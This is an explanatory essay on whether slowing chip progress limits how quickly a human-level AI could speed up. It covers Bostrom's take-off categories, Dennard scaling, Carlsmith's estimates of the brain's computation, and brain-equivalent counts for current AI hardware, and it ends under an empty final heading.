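# Moore's law and the speed of a superintelligence

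## The question and the terms it needs

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a computer chip doubles about every two years. For decades engineers used it to estimate how powerful future computers would be. In debates about artificial intelligence, writers also discuss it as a possible limit on how quickly an AI could become faster. Suppose an AI reached human level today, meaning it could do the intellectual work of a capable person at roughly a person's pace. Would it have to wait for new generations of chips before it could think ten or a thousand times faster? Some writers think so, and conclude that people would have a good deal of time to adapt. Others think the AI or its makers could find other ways to increase its speed, perhaps very quickly.

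### Superintelligence and take-off

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book defines a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*. A chess program does not qualify, because chess is only one domain. Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and take-off speed is how long that transition takes in calendar time.

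Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed ours. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind does, but much faster. The same forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares these to three ways of being a better baker, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

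These forms place different demands on hardware. According to the same notes, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding many chips might therefore provide many more minds without making any of them faster. Bostrom thinks the difference shrinks in the long run, since any of these kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

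Bostrom also sorts take-offs by length. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scheme has no category for lengths between days and months. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a related word, "foom". The critique *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses it for an AI that goes from the capability of a single human to that of human civilisation in days or hours.

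Bostrom's own expectation is a fast or moderate take-off, though the book does not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the next chapter, gives the simple model behind this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. The dispute about chips is mostly about recalcitrance. If better hardware arrives only on the chip industry's timetable, a great deal of effort may produce very little improvement.

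### Counting computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as working out the price of 1.2 kilograms of apples at 2.75 a kilogram. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A person doing one operation every second without stopping would need about 32 million years to do what a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in one second.

Throughput is the total computation a machine does per second, including everything it does in parallel. A bakery with ten ovens has ten times the throughput of a bakery with one. Serial speed is the number of steps a machine can complete per second when each step depends on the one before. A baker has to mix a cake before baking it and bake it before icing it, so nine more ovens won't finish that cake any sooner.

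An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A car driving through town at 50 kilometres an hour is one order of magnitude faster than someone walking at 5.

### What Moore's law covers

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, though, crowded chips come out defective too often, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number of components that minimized this cost at 50 in 1965, found that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, covering the years 1959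 to 1964. Caltech professor Carver Mead was the first to call the trend a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analyzed what had driven the trend. Complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to cleverer circuit and device design, which had left less and less silicon unused. He expected at most another factor of four from this source, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

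Moore's law now usually refers to the two-year version. The eighteen-month figure often given in popular accounts came from David House, an Intel executive, who was referring to computer performance rather than the number of components on a chip.

In a history of Moore's law, Mollick (2006) quotes a description of it as "the only stable ruler" for companies, but finds such praise hard to reconcile with the record. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson (2019) compared Intel's processors with the 1975 projection. The processors began to fall behind around 2000, and by 2018 they were behind by a factor of roughly 15, which is nearly four missed doublings, or about eight years of progress at the predicted rate.

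Moore's law is strictly about transistor counts. Three other quantities improved alongside it for so long that people often use its name for them too:

- Clock speed is the number of ticks per second at which a chip steps through its work. Of the three it bears most directly on serial speed.
- Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, and it determines how much throughput a given budget buys.
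- Energy per operation determines how much computation a given power supply can support, and how much heat a cooling system must carry away.

A manufacturer can double the number of transistors on a chip and use the added ones for more arithmetic units. This raises throughput without raising the clock speed. Much of the improvement in chips since the mid-2000s has come this way.

### Why clock speeds stalled

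In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), summarise the result: gates become faster, cheaper and more frugal, and the power per unit of area stays constant. The arithmetic is short. The energy a transistor needs to switch is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage. Halve all the dimensions and the voltage. Capacitance halves and the squared voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch costs an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors now fit in the same area, and each can switch twice as fast:

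4 × 2 × 1/8 = 1

The chip does eight times the switching but gives off the same heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. In his original 1965 article, Moore had already made the essential point that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

In practice, designers raised clock frequency about twofold per generation, more than the faster transistors alone would have allowed, and Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose thirtyfold even while voltages were falling. Then the voltages nearly stopped falling. A transistor switches on at a certain threshold voltage, and a chip that runs on a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to stay fast. But the current that leaks through a transistor that is switched off grows exponentially as the threshold drops. How sharply it grows depends on temperature and the charge of the electron, neither of which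 decreases as transistors shrink.

According to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), manufacturers hit two limits. They struggled to lower the supply voltage much below one volt, and the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. The article dates the end of rising clock frequencies to 2007. Hennessy and Patterson also write that Dennard scaling slowed sharply that year, and that almost nothing was left of it by 2012.

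If the voltage stays fixed, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per switch, so four times as many transistors running at twice the speed give off four times the heat (4 × 2 × 1/2). Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat doubles. Designers therefore held the clock at a few gigahertz (a few billion ticks per second) and put several processors on each chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed on less power, provided that the work can be divided between them.

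That proviso matters a lot for a mind. By Hennessy and Patterson's account, performance grew about 50% a year between 1986 and about 2002, and programmers could rely mostly on the hardware to make their programs faster. Once chips had several processors, programmers had to find tasks that could run in parallel.

### The constraint argument

The case for chips as a speed limit appears in a plain form in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. The essay declines to guess when machines will match the processing power of the brain. Whenever they do, it argues, they will not grow fast beyond that point, because Moore's law is slowing. Computing power is the first of five limits the essay describes; the others are algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world. Spelled out, the hardware part needs four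 premises:

1. An AI's speed of thought rises only with computing power.
2. The computing power available to it grows only as fast as the chip industry improves.
3. That industry keeps its human pace even when AI does the research.
4. No other route, whether better software, machines that already exist or another physical kind of hardware, gives large gains sooner.

If all four hold, take-off runs on the industry's clock. Let computing power double every two years, as a stand-in for whatever the true rate is. A year of waiting then makes the AI about 1.4 times faster. A tenfold speed-up takes nearly seven years and a thousandfold speed-up takes twenty. Superintelligence could still arrive, but a foom driven by faster thinking could not. (A mind might also get better without getting faster. Anyone who wants to exclude every kind of quick take-off has to read premise 4 as covering gains in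 quality too.)

People who expect large gains from software reject premises 1 and 4, because a better algorithm gets more thought out of the same number of operations. The essay acknowledges that algorithms have been improving quickly but predicts that those gains will run out too. In the discussion below it, its author concedes that the section making this prediction is the weakest of the five. Under premise 1, computing power is necessary for faster thought but need not be sufficient. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's view that sped-up thinkers would soon find themselves waiting on slower processes. This view is compatible with the constraint argument, and if Kelly is right, progress would be slower than the argument implies.

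Bostrom rejects premise 2. A project can get more computing power without better chips by buying more of the existing ones, and Bostrom thinks its computing power might grow by orders of magnitude that way. A commenter on the reading-group notes objects that if hardware is cheap and helpful, the project would probably have been using a lot of it already on the way to human level.

Believers in AI-designed chips disagree with premise 3. The essay replies that an AI may produce excellent hypotheses but must still test them in the physical world, which takes time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* more bluntly rejects take-offs in days or hours because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales, though it allows that this might change to some degree.

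Premise 4 was at the centre of a more recent exchange over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI of roughly human breadth. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers examines predictions of AGI from the standpoint of "the physical reality of computation". The notes to *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast with Dettmers and the researcher Dan Fu, summarise his core claim as being that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, will not improve meaningfully. This goes further than the constraint argument, which requires only that the chip industry improve slowly. Fu, who works for Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI, replied that engineers vastly underuse the chips they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his position as the claim that designing software and hardware together will unlock the next order of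 magnitude in performance. At one doubling every two years, the constraint argument would have an AI wait nearly seven years for a gain of that size.

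## How the brain's computing power is estimated

The constraint argument starts from a machine that already thinks about as well as a person. How long that machine would have to wait for better chips depends partly on how much computing it needs to think at that level. If it needs little, the first such AI may have plenty of spare hardware available, but if it needs a lot, the AI might occupy the largest machines in existence just to keep pace with one person. The human brain is the only system known to do everything a human mind does, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computing it would take to match it.

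*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) examines four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists. He calls the resulting numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### What the figure means

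A chip's FLOP/s rating is calculated from its known number of arithmetic units and their clock speed. A brain has no such units. It passes electrical pulses and chemicals between cells, and its FLOP/s rating depends on the task used to test it. Someone multiplying two long numbers in their head needs many seconds, and a great deal of neural activity, to do what a chip does in one operation, which puts the brain well under 1 FLOP/s. But a person can also recognise about ten pictures a second, and EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier built to use few operations, uses about a billion FLOP per picture. Measured that way, the brain manages about 10^10 FLOP/s.

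Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He gives examples with time limits, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He considers only the computer's inputs and outputs and leaves aside whether it would be conscious.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the work, compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available for study is made of steel. A builder who can work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but still won't know the smallest number that would do, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. It is also hard to say what it would mean for the steel bridge to be "equivalent"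 to some number of bricks.

The brain figure is a sufficient amount in the same sense, provided that the computer also has the right software and enough memory and memory bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. The software condition is hard to meet. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

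### Modelling the mechanisms

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. Cells called neurons carry most of these signals. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, that neuron fires too.

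A great deal else goes on inside a cell, but most of it may not need modelling. A process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out or summarise the rest. The largest part of the calculation is then a multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

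The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith takes an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The simplest estimate of the computation needed for each spike at each synapse is one FLOP, because a spike adds some amount to the next neuron's voltage, which a computer can do with a single addition. He allows up to 100 FLOPs to cover complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds.

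| Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike at a synapse | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |
| 10^15 | 10 | 100 | 10^18 |

The first and third rows are the ends of Carlsmith's range, and the second uses an intermediate value for every input. The inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Computation per spike has the widest range of the three inputs, with a high value 100 times its low value.

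Earlier writers differ most from Carlsmith on the firing rate. Many assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, and some neurons do fire that fast at times. But spikes take energy, and Lennie (2003), whom Carlsmith cites, calculated from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second. Even with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses, the average came to only 0.94. At 13 spikes per second per neuron, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body does. Recordings may have led people to overestimate the rate, since an electrode picks up active cells more easily than silent ones. Several of the experts still used rates of 1 to 10, and the last row of the table shows how those rates would change the estimate.

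Low precision also reduces the computing power needed. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers. Synapses seem to store far less. One estimate is at least 4.7 bits each, and other researchers suggest that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. A neuron's voltage carries perhaps 6 or 7 bits above the noise. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. Precision matters when comparing the result with a chip, because chips generally do more operations per second at lower precision.

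A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. That might look like a trivial addition, given that synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of at least a thousand. But a synapse in this scheme costs something only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second or less, while a model may have to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron has reached its threshold. The two factors roughly cancel. With 10^11 neurons, the costs for three common models are:

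- The simplest kind of artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds at one FLOP a time, needs 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. That comes to about 10^15.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17.

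Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and treats the computing power it requires as a high-end figure. His estimate for neuron firing therefore covers the same range as his estimate for synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. In the simplest theories, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, and each update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Some changes in the brain are also very slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or vanished over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning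 as well, but he counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charge through a neuron's membrane. If so, learning would take more computation, because there are many more ion channels than synapses.

The estimate could be higher if a simulation updated every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike had arrived. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, this would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this an engineering choice rather than something the brain's abilities require. His range may also be too high. About ten variables can sometimes describe the activity of thousands of neurons in a local network, which suggests that a computer could track the group instead of every cell in it. He finds the arguments for lower numbers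 stronger on the whole, but notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from a part

A second approach, the functional method, does not require knowing which biological details matter. Researchers take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure the computer's throughput, and scale that figure up to the whole brain.

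The best-known example is the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he allowed ten detections per second for each, since people stop seeing separate frames at about that rate:

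10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

He then multiplied by about 100,000, because the brain is about that much larger than the retina, and got 10^14.

Both steps are open to challenge. The estimate omits the retina's ability to anticipate motion, adapt to changes in light and react when an expected flash fails to appear. The multiplier depends on what one compares. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Carlsmith applies the full range of multipliers to Moravec's retina figure and gets 10^12 to 10^15.

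Newer models of the retina give much larger numbers. Batty and colleagues (2017) and Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send in response to natural images. Carlsmith extrapolates from these networks to 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, and from there to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. He gives these figures little weight as apparent evidence against his mechanistic range, and there is good reason to suspect that the networks are wasteful. One of them would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels, whereas EfficientNet-B2 uses about half of that to sort much larger colour images into a thousand categories, ten times a second. The retina networks also have a harder task than Moravec's robots did, since they must reproduce the spikes, not just find edges.

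Another estimate starts from the same classifier. Classifiers of this type detect some of the same features as the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, and researchers have used them to predict the activity of neurons there. The estimate assumes that the visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and uses 1% of its capacity for the kind of task a classifier does. It also assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much computing power as EfficientNet-B2, or 10^12 FLOP/s. That would match 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, so matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

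Carlsmith says he more or less made up the 1% and the factor of 100, and other plausible choices give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He also doubts that the 1% has a true value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex does many things besides naming objects, and in mice some of its activity reflects the animal's own movements. The classifier results do suggest that the mechanistic range is not far too low, but the method does not independently confirm 10^15.

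### Bounds from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could therefore do about 10^21 such operations per second. Using today's multiplication circuits, which erase about 500 bits per operation, would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

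This would be an upper bound on the brain's computing power if the brain worked by ordinary FLOP, but it may not. In principle, a computer can do long calculations while erasing almost no bits, and a brain that worked this way could do more than the bound allows. Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports thought it very unlikely that the brain does this, because everything known about its machinery is far from the limit. A typical spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

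The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a tighter version based on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the brain's energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to achieve as much as one FLOP does, which would limit the brain to at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument relies on a judgement about how efficient living cells are instead of on the Landauer limit, so it will not convince someone who thinks that cells have unknown and extremely energy-efficient ways of computing.

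The last of the four methods estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves around it. Extra arithmetic is of little use to a system that can't move much data, so the rate of communication is a clue to the amount of computing. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and does up to 10^14 FLOP/s, moves 10 times as much data over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If the brain's ratio of computing to communication is similar to the V100's, it needs no more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

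The research group AI Impacts got a higher estimate using the same idea. It counted spikes arriving at synapses, between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 per second, as steps through a network. Eight of the top supercomputers could perform about 500 to 600 FLOP for every such step they could take, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two results differ mostly because AI Impacts, in measuring the brain's communication, counted at least 200 times as many steps per second as Christiano counted bytes. Both estimates assume that a brain balances arithmetic and communication much as computers do, although engineers have changed that balance over time and evolution worked under different constraints. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate and puts little weight on them.

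### The central figure

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers. The term brain-equivalent means a throughput of 10^15 FLOP/s, unless a writer states another figure.

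The uncertainty is large even by the standards of chip progress. If the throughput a given budget buys doubles every two years, estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s imply dates nearly 27 years apart for when that budget could buy a brain's worth of computing. The choice of estimate need not affect what happens afterwards. The constraint argument concerns growth from human level onwards, and a tenfold gain takes just as long from any starting point. The estimate does affect how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level AI appears.

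### Earlier estimates and the cost of emulation

Carlsmith's central figure lies within the range that earlier writers proposed, although they reached their estimates in different ways. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each. In 2005, he also scaled up from software that located sounds and from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular personality, he allowed a thousand calculations for each spike at a synapse. In a 2008 roadmap, Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation at many levels of detail. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original.

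| Estimate, as Carlsmith reports it | What the computer must do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Match the brain, judging by the retina | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | One calculation per signal at a connection | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Match the brain, judging by two of its parts | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulate a personality (upper bound) | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Model the activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
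| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Model every neuron's spikes | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Model the chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Model the random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Many of these estimates use the same basic approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The differences between the simpler ones are often due to a single input. If Kurzweil had assumed that each connection carried one signal per second instead of 200, his 1999 figure would fall to 10^14. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of about 10^17 assumed 100 spikes per second. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^15.

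The estimates in the last rows of the table are much larger because an emulation has to compute everything at its level of detail, whether or not it affects what the brain can do. Finer detail means tracking more objects and updating them more often, and the two increases multiply. Attendees at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation leaned towards a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism, which would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

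Computer chips show how large the excess can be. A V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second, so someone who did not know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. When programmers simulated the 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor, a computer running at about a billion ticks per second simulated only about a thousand of the 6502's ticks per second.

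Estimates for brains are not necessarily too high by the same factor, because neurons are not transistors and nobody knows which level of description is right. But for a superintelligence built from scratch, the relevant estimate is the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. Only an approach that copies a human brain would need enough computing power to emulate one, and even that approach might need less once researchers learned which details they could leave out.

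### Disputes over what neurons compute

The technical disagreements reflect different starting points. Some neuroscientists start with a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving any of it out. Neither side can currently prove its case, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given circuit does, so nobody can test whether a simplified version still does it. Carlsmith wants a best guess, and argues that being unable to rule out a high number is no reason to expect one.

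**Dendrites** are the branching extensions on which a neuron receives most of its input. They can produce spikes of their own, and inputs that arrive close together can affect one another. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about two million times the central figure. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor. When the researchers removed its effects from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

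This is probably the best evidence for a very high number, but it has weaknesses. The researchers themselves expected that a smaller network might do the same job. They also required the network to predict the neuron's exact voltage and spikes, which may be much more detail than thinking requires. And a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. The researchers proposed, as a fair test, seeing whether a single living neuron can learn a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that it could.

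Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that dendrites should require little computation because their tree-like branching limits how many separate calculations they can do. If each addition takes one FLOP and the final step that turns the sum into an output takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, and each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies a ten-FLOP step before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total grows by a factor of about eleven.

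The argument has a gap, though, because it is based on one FLOP for every input at every time step, while the mechanistic estimate is based on one FLOP only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update a hundred branches every millisecond regardless of spikes, the computing power required could rise a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to update less often, but he regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty in how much computing power it takes to work out when neurons fire.

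**Glia and slow chemical signals.** Some glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, seem to take part in thinking, though scientists long thought they did little more than support neurons. In zebrafish, one type keeps track of evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then triggers a change in behaviour. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and alter how whole groups of cells respond.

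These signals clearly matter to behaviour, but researchers dispute whether modelling them would take much more computing power. Better counts put the ratio of glia to neurons at about one to one, rather than the ten to one that textbooks used to give, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If modelling each glial cell took as much computing power as modelling a neuron, glia would at most roughly double the total. Many of the drifting chemicals act over seconds or longer and reach many cells at once, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of some of them, so a computer could update such signals rarely. The neuroscientist Eve Marder cautioned that slow and fast processes interact in a real brain, and that researchers separate them partly for their own convenience.

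Speed can also raise the estimate. Some neurons connect directly through electrical synapses, which pass current continuously and may need updating at every time step. If each step is a millisecond and chemical synapses receive about one spike per second, electrical synapses would have to be a thousand times rarer to avoid dominating the computation. They are rarer, but Carlsmith doesn't say by how much, and relies mainly on the fact that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

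FLOP/s is a reasonable unit for the brain's computing power here, since the question is what a digital machine would need to do the same work. Some operations take few resources in living tissue but many on a digital chip. For example, two electrical currents that meet in a wire add together, whereas a digital adder needs many transistors. If the brain does much of its work this way, a count in FLOP would make it look more powerful than some other measure would.

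The more serious objection is that memory may be a tighter limit than FLOP/s. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every time step. Ten V100s reach 10^15 FLOP/s, but if each synapse takes about one byte to store, it would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s to hold a brain's worth of synapses in memory.

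## How machines and brains compare in raw throughput

In 2020 it took about ten of Nvidia's V100 chips to match the central estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^15 FLOP/s. A single newer chip now exceeds that estimate, and the largest data centre exceeds it by a factor of roughly a million. These comparisons depend heavily on the brain estimate, which Carlsmith puts between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and somewhat less on how the hardware is counted.

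### One chip, one data centre, all the chips

A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less circuitry, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak operations per second. An 8-bit format is sensible for the comparison because Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be enough to match a brain, and AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run their models.

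The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist and how much they can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses computing power in H100-equivalents: a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15. The newer GB200 does more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) equates 110,000 GB200 processors with 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each:

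2.5 × 2 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^15 operations per second

In practice, chips run below these ratings because their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips. If a GB200 completes 40% of its rated operations, which is within the range developers have reported for large training runs, it does 2 × 10^15 operations per second, or two brain-equivalents.

Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI and stands in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. It had about 946 megawatts of IT power, meaning the power available to its computing hardware, and held the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s:

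1.112 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^15 = 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second

At 40% this comes to 8.8 × 10^20, or 880,000 brain-equivalents. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The site is still growing. Epoch AI later put it at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the number of brain-equivalents by a third.

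Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the similar GB300s at the end of 2025, together roughly 40% of the world's supply of AI chips by FLOP/s. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they come to 8.5 million, so the whole supply was about 21 million H100-equivalents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the supply kept growing at that rate through 2026, it is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, or 10^23 operations per second.

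| Hardware | Operations per second at 40% of rating | Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 | 2 × 10^15 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 8.8 × 10^20 | 88 million | 880,000 | 8,800 |
| AI chips sold worldwide, late 2026 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 |

On the low estimate of the brain's computation, the world's AI chips have the raw throughput of about half the human population. On the high estimate, they match the population of a medium-sized city, and it takes 50 chips to match one brain. This ten-thousandfold range is much larger than the uncertainty about the hardware. If a fifth of the chips sold are still in warehouses or unfinished buildings, a count of 40 million brain-equivalents falls to 32 million. If matching a brain takes 16-bit arithmetic, the counts halve, and if chips achieve only 10% of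 their rated throughput, the counts fall to a quarter.

### A gap that has changed sign

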